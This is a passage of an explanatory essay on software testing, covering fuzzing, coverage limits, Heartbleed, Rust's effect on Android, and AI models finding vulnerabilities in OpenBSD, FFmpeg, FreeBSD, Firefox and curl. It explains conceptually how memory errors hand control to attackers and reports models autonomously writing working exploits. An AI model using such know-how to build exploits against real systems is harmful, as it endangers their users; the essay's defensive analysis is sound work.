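3. The fuzzer picks a saved input, copies it and changes the copy at random, for example by flipping bits or by deleting, repeating or overwriting stretches of it.
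4. It runs the program on the altered copy.
5. If the program followed a new branch, or went round a loop a markedly different number of times, the fuzzer saves the copy alongside the seeds. Otherwise it throws the copy away.
6. If the program crashed or hung, the fuzzer sets the input aside for a person to examine.
7. It goes back to step 3, often hundreds or thousands of times a second.

Watching only for crashes misses some errors. For example, a line of exactly 512 characters would make fingerd write one byte too many, but the program would keep running if that byte overwrote nothing important. Developers therefore usually fuzz with a *sanitizer*, instrumentation that stops a program as soon as a given kind of error occurs. A sanitizer for memory errors puts forbidden zones around each block of memory and checks every access, so it would stop fingerd at the extra byte. It slows the program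 and can report only errors that some input triggers.

WebP image files begin with the four letters RIFF, and a program may reject any file that doesn't. Without guidance, a fuzzer trying random bytes has a one in 256⁴ chance of getting all four right, so it needs 2³², or about 4.3 billion, attempts on average. At a thousand attempts a second, this takes about seven weeks.

If the program checks the letters one at a time and stops at the first wrong one, an input starting with R gets one branch further than the others, so the fuzzer saves it and modifies copies of it. The second letter then takes another 256 attempts on average, and so do the third and fourth. The total is 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts, which take about a second.

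This example relies on two assumptions that favour the method. The first is that the fuzzer always changes the right byte. If it picks a byte at random in a file of 1,000 bytes, it needs about a million attempts, which is still some 4,000 times fewer than blind guessing. The second is that the program compares byte by byte. If the compiler merges the four checks into one, the fuzzer can't detect a half-correct guess and again needs 2³² attempts, unless it has some way round the problem, as many fuzzers do. AFL++, for instance, accepts a dictionary of words that the program is likely to recognise, and any valid WebP file among the seeds would already contain the letters.

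### Ten utilities in 2026

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) tried both methods on the latest releases of ten Linux utilities and found 19 distinct failures in eight of them. Random input alone made five of the ten fail. These rates aren't comparable with the 12% found in 2020, because the researchers chose a few utilities they knew well and added guided fuzzing.

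Some of the mistakes had appeared in earlier studies. The shell dash treats a byte as a signed number when looking up an entry in a table, so certain characters make it look before the table's start. The same mistake had crashed the equation formatter eqn in the first study. The file-transfer program tnftp crashed on an unmatched quotation mark because of a fault in a shared library, libedit. The group had already described that fault in its 2020 study, but publishing it had not got it repaired everywhere.

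The researchers also had AI agents rewrite all ten utilities from the manuals, and the new versions had only five failures in total. Two were crashes, both of which came from external libraries. This is evidence against the idea that long use makes a program robust, because the new programs had no history of use. But the agents had audited their own code with sanitizers in up to 20 rounds, and some of the new versions do less than the originals. The new tnftp, for example, silently drops accented letters typed at its prompt, which is one reason it avoids a crash in libedit. Ten programs are also a small sample. Still, the result suggests that deliberately searching for memory errors can protect a program against strange input better than decades of ordinary use.

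Guided fuzzing with AFL++ found 17 of the 24 failures across both sets of programs, and plain random input, the 1988 method, found 11, with only four in common. The results differed partly because AFL++ couldn't operate the text viewer `less`, which needs a terminal, so all three crashes in `less` came from random input. The random tests also varied a program's options and its data together, while AFL++ varied one at a time.

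### Fuzzing around the clock

Since 2016, Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free service that tests open-source projects with guided fuzzers. The service downloads each project's latest code, fuzzes it, emails the developers about any failure and later checks their repair. By Google's count in May 2025, OSS-Fuzz had helped to find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects. Many of these projects are libraries that other software depends on, and their users had mostly been content with them.

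The total doesn't separate old faults from new ones. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), which covers about a million OSS-Fuzz sessions, found that many bugs were already in the code when a project joined, so the fuzzers found bugs at a high rate early on. The *k*/*t* law from the previous section predicts that this rate will decline smoothly if the code stays the same. But *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021), by Ding and Le Goues, examined 23,907 bugs from 316 projects and found long stretches with few discoveries, interrupted by sudden spikes.

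A fuzzer that stops finding bugs may only have run out of new code it can reach. Someone has to write a fuzz target, a small piece of code that passes the generated bytes to the part of the library under test, and any part without a target gets little or no fuzzing. Ding and Le Goues cite an industry report that developers needed training to write targets and that shortcuts such as switching off error reporting could hide bugs from the fuzzer.

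### SQLite and the limits of full coverage

SQLite is a small database engine that runs inside phones, web browsers and many other products. Few programs have had more testing. Its developers maintain about 156,000 lines of code in the library and 590 times as many lines of tests. The tests of the core achieve full branch coverage, taking every branch each way at least once. They also meet a stricter standard, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires them to show that each condition in a compound decision can change the outcome by itself. Aviation authorities require MC/DC for the most critical flight software. The blogger Voss dates SQLite's compliance to August 2009.

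When AFL appeared five years later, fuzzers began finding many problems in SQLite. Most of the inputs AFL found broke assertions, which are checks the programmers had written for conditions they believed always held. A fair number crashed the program, and a few made it compute a wrong result.

This is possible because coverage counts each branch separately. If a program makes twenty independent yes-or-no decisions, two tests can cover both outcomes of every decision, but there are more than a million combinations of outcomes. Coverage also doesn't measure the size of the data. The two lines of fingerd shown earlier contain no branches, so a single query about a user called "smith" would cover them completely.

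Another explanation from SQLite's developers is that code that meets MC/DC tends to contain few defensive checks, because a check for something that supposedly cannot happen creates a branch that no test can reach. Without those checks, a strange input can get further into the program and do more damage. They write that MC/DC testing seems to work well for software that must be robust in normal use, while fuzzing is good for making it robust against malicious attack. Code can still meet MC/DC and have defensive checks. SQLite's developers keep many of them and mark them so that the coverage measurement ignores them.

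This is one team's judgement, without bug counts to support it. But the team had spent years on full coverage and still maintains it, so it had little reason to play down what coverage achieves. The team also says the coverage tests make repairs safer, because when a fuzzer finds a fault, developers can change the code quickly with little risk of breaking something else.

The team now spends most of its testing compute on fuzzing. In late 2018 it introduced its own fuzzer, dbsqlfuzz, which alters the database file and the commands sent to it at the same time. Earlier fuzzers altered only one or the other and missed obscure faults that dbsqlfuzz found. It checks about half a billion cases a day. Since its arrival, reports from outside fuzzers have almost stopped, and OSS-Fuzz now finds only the occasional problem in newly written code.

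A defender can find nearly all the faults that a given kind of fuzzer will detect, but that still leaves faults of other kinds. The researcher Manuel Rigger built fuzzers that look for incorrect answers instead of crashes, and he found many cases where SQLite computed one. An ordinary fuzzer could have run the same commands without reporting anything, because it cannot check whether an answer is correct.

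### The price of one more bug

The computing power needed to find more bugs rises steeply. Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk measured this in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020) by running two coverage-guided fuzzers on almost three hundred open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. With twice as many machines, a defender can find the same bugs again in half the time, but finding additional bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. In their example, each extra bug per day might require doubling the number of machines.

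The model from the previous section explains why both can be true. If one machine has a chance *q* of finding a particular fault in a day, *M* machines find it in about 1/(*qM*) days, so doubling *M* halves the wait. If each tenfold range of fault rates contains the same number of faults, each tenfold increase in searching exposes about 2.3*k* new faults, so finding one more requires multiplying the machine-days by e^(1/*k*). When *k* is 1.44, this factor is 2, and finding ten more faults in the same day requires 1,024 times as many machines. A defender who wants one new fault every day would have to double the number of machines daily.

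For a defender who starts first, this is fairly good news, for the same reason that Brian's testing slowed Paddy down once fault rates varied widely. Suppose the defender fuzzes for *D* machine-days and repairs everything found, and an attacker then runs the same fuzzer on the same code for *A* machine-days. A fault counts only if the first search misses it and the second finds it, so the attacker can expect to find

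∫ (*k*/*q*) × exp(−*qD*) × (1 − exp(−*qA*)) d*q* ≈ *k* ln(1 + *A*/*D*)

faults, where ln is the natural logarithm. With *k* at 1.44 and equal effort, that is one fault. If the defender has a hundred times as many machine-days, it is about one seventieth of a fault.

But an attacker can use a different fuzzer. Böhme and Falk held the fuzzer fixed, and the calculation assumes the same. Someone with a better way of altering inputs, or a new fuzz target, starts on a new curve, where the first faults take little computing to find. The SQLite developers did this to their own program with dbsqlfuzz. A new idea may therefore help an attacker or a defender more than a thousand extra machines would.

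### An image that no fuzzer drew

Some faults are almost impossible for a fuzzer to find. In September 2023, Apple and Citizen Lab, a Toronto research group that tracks spyware, reported a flaw in libwebp, Google's library for displaying WebP images. Chrome and many other programs used the library, and someone was already exploiting the flaw. It had been in the code since 2014, and OSS-Fuzz had fuzzed the library for years without finding it.

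Ben Hawkes, who used to lead Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, explains the flaw in *The WebP 0day* (2023). A compressed WebP image contains lists of numbers, which the library uses to build five lookup tables side by side in one block of memory. The programmers had worked out the largest size each table could need. For the simplest kind of file, these sizes are 654, 630, 630, 630 and 410 entries, so the programmers set aside room for 2,954 entries in total.

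Those limits are correct for well-formed lists. But the library filled in a table before checking that the list was well formed, and certain malformed lists produced a table that was too big. Even then, the extra entries usually landed in space the other tables had left unused. The library wrote past the end of the block only when an image had four tables at or very near their maximum size, followed by a malformed fifth.

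Guided fuzzing is almost no help here. In the RIFF example, each correct letter opened a new branch, so the fuzzer saved the input. A WebP table that grows from 500 entries to 600 uses the same branches as before, so the fuzzer is unlikely to save the image that caused the growth. It would have to find hundreds of suitable numbers by chance, more or less at once. A sanitizer would have caught the overflow immediately if any input had produced it, but a coverage report could show every line of the table-building code as tested even if none had.

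A person who reads the code and asks whether 2,954 entries are always enough is much more likely to find the flaw than a fuzzer is, though nobody has said how the attackers found it. Fuzzers also missed a flaw in the video library FFmpeg that a language model later found.

### How much a crash proves

An input that crashes a program every time proves that the program has a fault that some input can reach. Few bug-finding methods other than fuzzing give such firm evidence. However, the crash may happen only because the fuzz target calls a library in a way that no real application does.

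A fault found by fuzzing may not be useful to an attacker. In the 2026 experiments, the search program grep hung on patterns with many plus signs in a row. Each additional sign can double the memory required, and 27 of them can take more than 100 gigabytes. The maintainers of the GNU C library class this behaviour as a bug, not a vulnerability. They are surely right for someone searching files on a laptop, but the behaviour would be a problem for a public website that accepted such patterns from strangers. The calculator dc failed in the same study because it was computing an enormous power, which arguably isn't a fault.

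Counting faults is also hard. Thousands of crashing inputs may all come from one mistake, and fuzzers sort them by rough rules, such as which branches the program took. Klees and colleagues, in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), checked these rules on a program whose repairs they could trace, and found that tens of thousands of crashes counted as unique came from just nine faults. They also reviewed 32 research papers on fuzzing and found problems with the experiments in every one. Because fuzzing is random, two runs of the same tool can give different results, yet many researchers had compared tools on too few runs or without a statistical test.

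Six years later, *SoK* (2024), by Schloegel and colleagues, examined 150 newer papers and found that many still disregarded the advice on statistics. Some researchers had also obtained CVE entries of questionable quality for the bugs they reported. These problems weaken claims that one fuzzer outperforms another or that a tool found many vulnerabilities. They weaken the Wisconsin studies much less, because those studies traced failures to particular mistakes in the source code.

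None of these experiments can show how many faults remain, and Miller and his co-authors admitted in their first paper that they could not even estimate the number. But a statistical method that ecologists use to judge how many species a survey has missed can also estimate how likely a fuzzer is to reach new code. If a fuzzer has tried *n* random inputs, and *f* branches have been reached by exactly one of them, the chance that the next input reaches a new branch is roughly *f*/*n*. Once new branches stop appearing, further random inputs will probably find few more.

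A guided fuzzer breaks the assumption behind this estimate, because a fault that was almost impossible to hit on the first day may become easy once the fuzzer has saved the right input. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), found that the standard estimate therefore puts the remaining risk far too low, and that an engineer who trusts it might stop orders of magnitude too early. They offer corrected estimates, but these still cover only what the same fuzzer would find if it ran for longer.

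## Searches by language models in 2025 and 2026

Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text and code, can now search for faults by reading a program's code, as a person might have done with libwebp. A model reads part of the code and identifies a possible error that some input could trigger. It then builds such an input and runs the program to see whether the error occurs.

A model can go directly to a combination of values even when a guided fuzzer would get no feedback that it was getting closer. It can also find errors that cause no crash. SecurityWeek (2026) describes one that the security firm Aisle found with its AI tool in libcurl, a library for transferring files. The library could keep using an open connection after the application had changed the certificate it uses to identify itself. An ordinary fuzzer would have recorded only a successful transfer.

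The curl project, which develops libcurl, estimates that its software has about thirty billion installations. In *curl up 2026 summary*, the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg (2026), lists other things the new tools can do. They can detect when a comment does not match what the code does, or when the code breaks the rules of a network protocol. They can also check code written for machines on which the developers cannot run their usual analysers.

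### A test with known answers

One way to measure a search is to hide some flaws and count how many it finds. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The seven teams in the final had built systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. According to the winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025), the organisers planted flaws in projects from the OSS-Fuzz collection.

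According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams together found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43 (61%), with repairs taking 45 minutes on average. DARPA's results page instead gives 86% and 68%, which match the same counts out of a total of 63, so the organisers probably left seven flaws out of that calculation. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37%.

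The organisers knew how many flaws they had planted, so they could also count the ones the teams missed, which nobody can do for ordinary software. Of the 70 flaws, 16 were not found by any team. The systems would probably miss a larger share of old flaws, because years of use and fuzzing have already removed the ones that are easy to find.

The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs, according to *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* by ARPA-H, the US health research agency. Their systems repaired 11 of the Java flaws but, CyberScoop reports, none of the C flaws.

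Language models did only part of this work. A news item in Team Atlanta's *Latest News & Coverage* describes the winning system as a fuzzer enhanced with language models. The teams spent $359,000 on computing in the final, including $82,000 on language models. The competition therefore can't show how much the models would have found by themselves.

### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic described a search that relied much more heavily on the model. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a new model that the company had decided not to release generally. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain interesting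 bugs. Each copy read code, tested its guesses by running the program, and reported either that it had found nothing or a flaw with an input to demonstrate it. Another copy then filtered out reports that were correct but unimportant.

The researchers concentrated on memory errors, partly because a sanitizer can confirm them. Language models sometimes invent bugs, but an invented memory error doesn't trigger the sanitizer. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Opus 4.6, and all of them were real.

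A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. With a model like this, Anderson's lone attacker, Paddy, would need money more than spare time.

### Numbers that real traffic never contains

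The most serious OpenBSD flaw was 27 years old. Computers that exchange data over the internet number the bytes they send, and the receiver confirms which ones have arrived. In 1998 OpenBSD added a feature that lets the receiver confirm separate ranges, so the sender resends only the missing bytes. The sender keeps a list of the gaps. When a confirmation arrives, the code deletes any gap that the confirmation fills, then adds any new gap further along to the end of the list.

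The code checked that the end of each confirmed range was plausible, but it didn't check the start. This was usually harmless, because confirming bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as confirming bytes 1 to 10. The machine crashed only if a single confirmation deleted the last gap and added a new one, because the code then tried to attach the new gap to an entry that no longer existed. For this to happen, the range had to start at or before the gap and after the highest byte confirmed so far. Since the gap comes before that byte, no number should meet both conditions.

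But the byte numbers return to zero after about 4.3 billion, much as the hours on a clock start again after twelve. OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by, in effect, taking the shorter way round the dial. Suppose the gap starts at 1 o'clock and the highest confirmed byte is at 3. Then 8 o'clock is five hours before 1 and five hours after 3, so a range that starts at 8 meets both conditions.

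An honest receiver never sends such a number, because it confirms only data it has recently received, and the numbers for those data lie close together. Ordinary traffic would never trigger this flaw, so it did even less harm in normal use than Hoare's gentle errors. OpenBSD's users therefore saw no sign of it in twenty-seven years of normal service, although anyone who could connect to their machines could have crashed them.

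The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg. In the common H.264 format, each frame consists of one or more slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. It marks positions that belong to no slice with 65,535, the largest number that fits in a table entry. Real video has only a few slices per frame, so the marker never matches the number of an actual slice. But if someone builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one is number 65,535, because the count starts at zero. FFmpeg then treats a nonexistent block as part of that slice and writes outside its allocated memory.

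According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem. Those tests were good evidence that the line handled frames with few slices correctly, but the error depends on the number of slices. As with the WebP tables, a larger number does not make the program take a new branch that would guide a fuzzer towards the error.

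FFmpeg's developers introduced the marker in 2003, and it became dangerous only when they reorganised the code in 2010. Carlini and colleagues expect the flaw to be hard to turn into a working exploit, because an attacker can write only a few bytes out of bounds. The flaw is therefore good evidence that heavy testing can miss a fault, but much weaker evidence that attackers could have exploited what the tests missed.

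A flaw in FreeBSD, another Unix system, was far more dangerous. For 17 years, its file-sharing server would copy up to 400 bytes from the network into a space with only 96 bytes left. This was nearly the same mistake as the one in fingerd, and it could give a stranger on the internet complete control of the machine. The model found the flaw and wrote a working exploit without human help. Carlini and colleagues suggest that people skip such code because they assume somebody has already checked it, whereas a model can search almost every important file.

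### Thousands of undisclosed findings

Anthropic says the model found thousands more vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Before reporting them to maintainers, the company paid outside security experts to check them. In 198 reports reviewed by hand, the experts gave the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time and a rating within one level 98% of the time. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if this agreement holds for the remaining findings, they include more than a thousand critical vulnerabilities.

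The percentages make that estimate look more certain than it is. Anthropic sent its contractors the most severe findings first, so the 198 reports may not be typical of the rest. The model's rating may also have influenced the contractors if they saw it before choosing their own. And agreement about the reports the model wrote gives no information about the flaws it missed.

Outsiders could check very little of this in April, because maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the findings and Anthropic was withholding details of the rest. The company published cryptographic fingerprints of some documents so that it could later prove it had them at the time, but it acknowledges that a fingerprint proves nothing about a document's contents. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in impressive results from its own model. The OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD flaws are better evidence, since other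 people can inspect the code.

The study also lacks a proper control group, since nobody gave human auditors or a fuzzing team $20,000 to search the same version of OpenBSD. Decades of earlier review provide a rough comparison, but they can't show what a new human search would have found.

Anthropic compared its own models by running each one once on about 7,000 entry points into projects from the OSS-Fuzz collection and grading the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached the lowest level in 150 to 175 cases, the second level in about 100 and the third in one. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, a few at the next two, and ten at the highest level, complete control of the program. These projects were already open to continuous fuzzing, so the result supports the view that fuzzing misses many faults.

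In October 2026 Anthropic expanded a programme that gives approved security professionals access to Mythos Preview's successors, including Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1.

### Firefox

In Firefox 148, developers fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs found with Opus 4.6, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. If those 22 were among the 112 real bugs that Anthropic had sent, only about one in five mattered for security. An early version of Mythos Preview then led to 271 fixes in Firefox 150.

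The rise from 22 to 271 can't show how much better the newer model is, because Mozilla doesn't say how long it searched with each model, and its team had gained experience in between. But the first search had removed some of the easier bugs, which made the second search harder. Mozilla also doesn't break down the 271 by severity.

The difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was clearest in writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues asked both to attack the same set of Firefox flaws, which Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla had since patched. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out the sandbox that normally separates a web page from the rest of the computer, so a real attacker would have needed at least one more flaw. Mythos Preview also found many memory errors in the Linux kernel, some of which an attacker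 could trigger over a network, but existing defences prevented it from writing a working exploit for a remote attack, even after several thousand scans. It did write several exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

Mozilla adds that an elite human researcher could have found every Firefox bug it had seen. If so, a well-funded attacker could have found them too, and the model mainly made the search cheaper. Mozilla expects this to help defenders. Until recently, defenders could use fuzzers to find and remove some flaws, but an attacker could spend months of expert work on a flaw that fuzzers miss. If a machine can find whatever an expert can, defenders can search for those flaws too. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that this helps defenders, provided that developers can patch the flaws and get the patches to users quickly.

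### What the curl developers received

Stenberg's account is a useful check because he doesn't sell a model and is impatient with exaggerated claims. Through 2025 the curl project received so many worthless AI-written reports, some describing functions that didn't exist, that it stopped paying for bug reports in February 2026. The reports then improved abruptly. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that almost every report by then involved AI and that 15–16% described a confirmed vulnerability, a slightly higher share than before AI tools arrived. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Developers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had noticed the same trend, though he calls his poll unscientific.

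In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl and sent Stenberg the results. The table compares these results with those from a later scan by OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service, and with other reports from 2026.

| Reports to curl in 2026 | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Real bugs but not vulnerabilities | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |
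| Other reports | — | 15–16% in April | about 43% | the rest |

The one vulnerability confirmed in May was of low severity. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing, since other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. He recognised that those tools had come first, when there were more easy bugs to find. The *k*/*t* law predicts that bugs become harder to find as testing continues, so one disappointing scan of an unusually well-tested program isn't strong evidence against the model.

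The three false alarms in May do not conflict with Firefox's 112 correct reports out of 112, because the claims were of a different kind. A sanitizer can confirm a memory error, but the scan found no memory-safety vulnerabilities in curl. Its claims were about whether the program's behaviour was acceptable, and the three false alarms concerned behaviour that the project's documentation already described. Stenberg still finds the tools poor at this kind of judgement, and in his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he calls AI great at finding bugs but weak at understanding security context.

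In September an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner found a more serious flaw, which could let a malicious server make curl use memory after releasing it and, in the worst case, run the attacker's code. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the project rated the flaw high severity, a rating it had given only twice since 2021. An attack would succeed only under unusual conditions, and a crash was much more likely. If the flaw was already in the code in May, the Mythos Preview scan missed it.

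The November scan is the best evidence about ordinary use. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities were real problems, but only five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. The project had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, which partly explains the low number. He adds that AI tools tend to find bugs that no user ran into. These bugs resemble Hoare's gentle errors, and many are as unimportant in practice as Hoare supposed. Some appear only with combinations of options so strange that no real application would use them.

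Checking so many reports takes a lot of work. By late May the curl developers were receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024, and in July they stopped accepting them for a month. In his October slides, Stenberg quotes the company Contrast Security on a scan of a business application that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Spending half an hour of an engineer's time on each finding would cost $128,000, not including fixes.

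Many of the reports curl receives are now detailed duplicates, because several people run similar tools on the same code. This overlap helps defenders because they are more likely to have already found whatever an attacker finds. But it also makes attackers more likely to find the flaws that well-meaning researchers find, and Stenberg expects attackers to benefit until developers have fixed the flaws and users have installed the new versions.

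## Memory-safety bugs in deployed code

The flaws in fingerd, libwebp, FFmpeg and FreeBSD all let a program access memory it was not supposed to use. Such errors have long been the largest group of serious vulnerabilities in programs written in C and C++, the languages used for most operating systems and browsers. Programmers can prevent nearly all of them by writing in a memory-safe language instead.

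### How a memory error gives away control

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered boxes, each holding one byte, enough for a single letter. When a program needs to store something, it reserves a run of boxes and records the number of the first one, called a pointer. When it has finished, it frees the boxes so that another part of the program can use them. C and C++ leave it to the programmer to make sure the program stays within the boxes it reserved and stops using them once they are freed.

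The error in fingerd is an *out-of-bounds write*, or buffer overflow, in which a program writes outside the block of memory it reserved. Often nobody notices, because the overwritten memory was unused or the program replaces its contents before reading them again.

A *use after free* happens when one part of a program frees some memory and another part keeps using the old pointer. For example, a browser might free the memory for a picture that has left the page while a timer still holds the picture's address. If the timer goes off a moment later, the old contents are probably still there and everything works. The error causes trouble only if the program has already reused that memory for something else.

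A program stores the addresses of instructions it will run later, such as those for drawing a picture, among its ordinary data. An attacker who gets the browser to put text of their choosing into memory it has freed can replace one of these addresses. When a timer later causes the browser to use that address, the processor jumps to the one the attacker supplied. An out-of-bounds write can also change a stored address, as the Morris worm's did.

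Modern systems make this harder than it was in 1988. They block the execution of instructions from memory meant for data, and they place code and data at unpredictable addresses. So an attacker usually strings together pieces of the program's own code, and first needs to read memory to find those pieces. An out-of-bounds read makes that possible, and sometimes it reveals enough secrets that the attacker needs nothing else.

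### Heartbleed

The best-known out-of-bounds read was in OpenSSL, a library that many web servers use to encrypt their connections. The encryption protocol has an optional "heartbeat" message that lets one computer check that the other is still there. The sender supplies some text and states its length, and the receiver sends the same text back.

An honest client might send the four letters "bird" with a stated length of 4. OpenSSL would reserve space for a reply of that length, copy four bytes from where the request was stored, and send them. It never compared the stated length with the number of bytes it had received. This didn't affect honest clients, because the length they sent was always correct.

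An attacker could send "bird" and state that it was 65,535 bytes long. OpenSSL would copy the four letters, along with roughly the next 64 kilobytes of the server's memory, into its reply. That memory might hold other users' passwords or the private key the server uses to prove its identity. The attacker could repeat the request as often as they liked. OpenSSL reserved enough space for the reply, so the copying damaged nothing, the server kept running, and its normal logs showed no sign of an attack.

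A programmer added the faulty code at the end of 2011, and it reached users in March 2012. Researchers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently, and OpenSSL's developers released a fix on 7 April 2014. The fix added a few lines that compare the stated length with the real one and silently drop the message if it is too short, as the protocol's specification already required. It could not protect keys that had already leaked, so owners of affected servers also had to replace their keys.

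In the earlier model, Heartbleed's *q* for honest traffic was zero. Understaffing probably also helped the bug survive. According to the French article *Le manque de personnel et de financement explique la récente secousse*, OpenSSL then had one full-time developer and received less than $2,000 a year in donations.

### From 70% to under 20%

In 2019 Microsoft reported that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory errors, a share that had hardly changed in over a decade. A year later the developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, found about the same share among their security bugs of high or critical severity, and about half of those memory errors were uses after free. The two figures are not quite the same measurement, since Microsoft counted all the vulnerabilities it had catalogued. But Microsoft and Google had both spent heavily on testing,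 so the agreement suggests that finding and fixing memory errors had not reduced their share.

Google took a different approach with Android, its phone operating system, and *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) explains the reasoning. From about 2019, Android's programmers wrote more and more of their new code in memory-safe languages, chiefly Rust, Java and Kotlin, and left most of the old code alone. The counts for 2019 come from The Hacker News (2025), and the shares and the 2024 count come from Google. The last row is calculated from these figures and assumes that both sources counted the same things.

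| Android vulnerabilities | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 223 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) |
| Share of all vulnerabilities | 76% | 24% |
| All other kinds | about 70 | about 114 |

Memory errors' share of vulnerabilities fell partly because other kinds became more common, but the number of memory errors also dropped by more than four fifths. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share was below 20% by November 2025.

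According to Google, the number fell so far while most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages because vulnerabilities are concentrated in new code. If every vulnerability has the same chance of being found and fixed in any given year, the share still present after *t* years is exp(−*t*/*L*), where *L* is the average lifetime. Using the lifetimes seen in Android and Chromium, Google calculates that five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, which corresponds to an average lifetime of 2.5 years. With the lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured across open-source projects in 2022, the factor is 3.4, which corresponds to an average of about 4.1 years.

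Google also simulated a code base that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to move its new code to safe languages. Even though the unsafe code kept growing, the number of memory errors fell, because programmers added new errors more slowly than people found old ones.

### How much of the fall is due to Rust?

The number of known memory errors clearly fell as the language of new code changed, but Google's own formula gives a reason to doubt that the change of language caused the whole fall. If Android's programmers had stopped adding memory errors completely in 2019, the yearly count would have fallen from 223 to about 30 by 2024 with an error lifetime of 2.5 years, or to about 66 with a lifetime of 4.1 years. The projected figure was 36, but the programmers hadn't stopped. Vander Stoep's data show that they added far more C++ than Rust from 2020 to 2022. The count therefore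 fell about as fast as it would have if they had written no unsafe code, or faster.

So something else probably helped, and Google suggests it was the company's parallel work on making the unsafe code safer. The count could also have changed because outsiders searched more or less hard for bugs, and we can't rule this out from the totals. Google itself attributes a small rise in 2023 to an unusually high number of reports.

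The decay formula gives every vulnerability the same chance of discovery, but Adams found that faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. If vulnerabilities also differ widely in how easily they are found, the easy ones disappear early and the rest last much longer than the formula predicts. With an average lifetime of 4.1 years, it implies that only about one vulnerability in 740 will survive for 27 years, as the OpenBSD flaw did. The average also omits flaws that are still hidden, because researchers can measure a flaw's lifetime only after somebody has found it. Researchers have therefore shown only that the density of *known* vulnerabilities falls with age. This matters because Google's conclusion that there is no need to rewrite all the old code depends on the assumption that attackers will search it no better than people have so far.

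Comparing languages provides stronger evidence. Google found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with Google's historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++.

The Rust rate is based on a single flaw, so it is very uncertain, but the uncertainty is small compared with the difference between the languages. A 95% confidence interval for a count of one extends to about 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines, which is still about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. The Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to search it. If the average line is two years old and flaws in Rust are as easy to find as flaws in C++, people would have found about 40–55% of them by now. Correcting for this roughly doubles the Rust figure and leaves most of the gap.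 Google's teams may also have picked Rust for work that suited it, but that seems unlikely to explain a factor of several hundred, especially since Rust's compiler rejects most of these errors.

Android's data on reliability are less dramatic. To roll back a change is to withdraw it quickly because it caused an unexpected problem. In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source*, Hasnain (2024) quotes Google's post as reporting that Rust changes had less than half the rollback rate of C++ changes. A year later, Vander Stoep put the rate for medium and large Rust changes at about a quarter of the C++ rate. Rust changes also needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review.

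Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size made by overlapping groups of Google engineers. This helps rule out that Rust only attracted better programmers, but the engineers may still have used Rust and C++ in different parts of the system. Rollbacks mostly reflect problems that show up soon after a change, in testing or normal use. Whatever the cause, security improved without making the software less reliable.

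### Why a language rule is different from a repair

A repair removes one fault, and only after somebody has found it. Rust's compiler enforces rules about memory use before the program runs. Each piece of memory has one owner at a time, and the compiler works out how long every reference to it stays valid. If a reference might outlive the memory, the compiler rejects the program, which prevents use after free. Some mistakes depend on values known only when the program runs, such as a list position taken from user input. For these, the compiler adds a check that stops the program if the position is out of range. Java frees memory only when no part of the program can still reach it, and it checks positions in much the same way.

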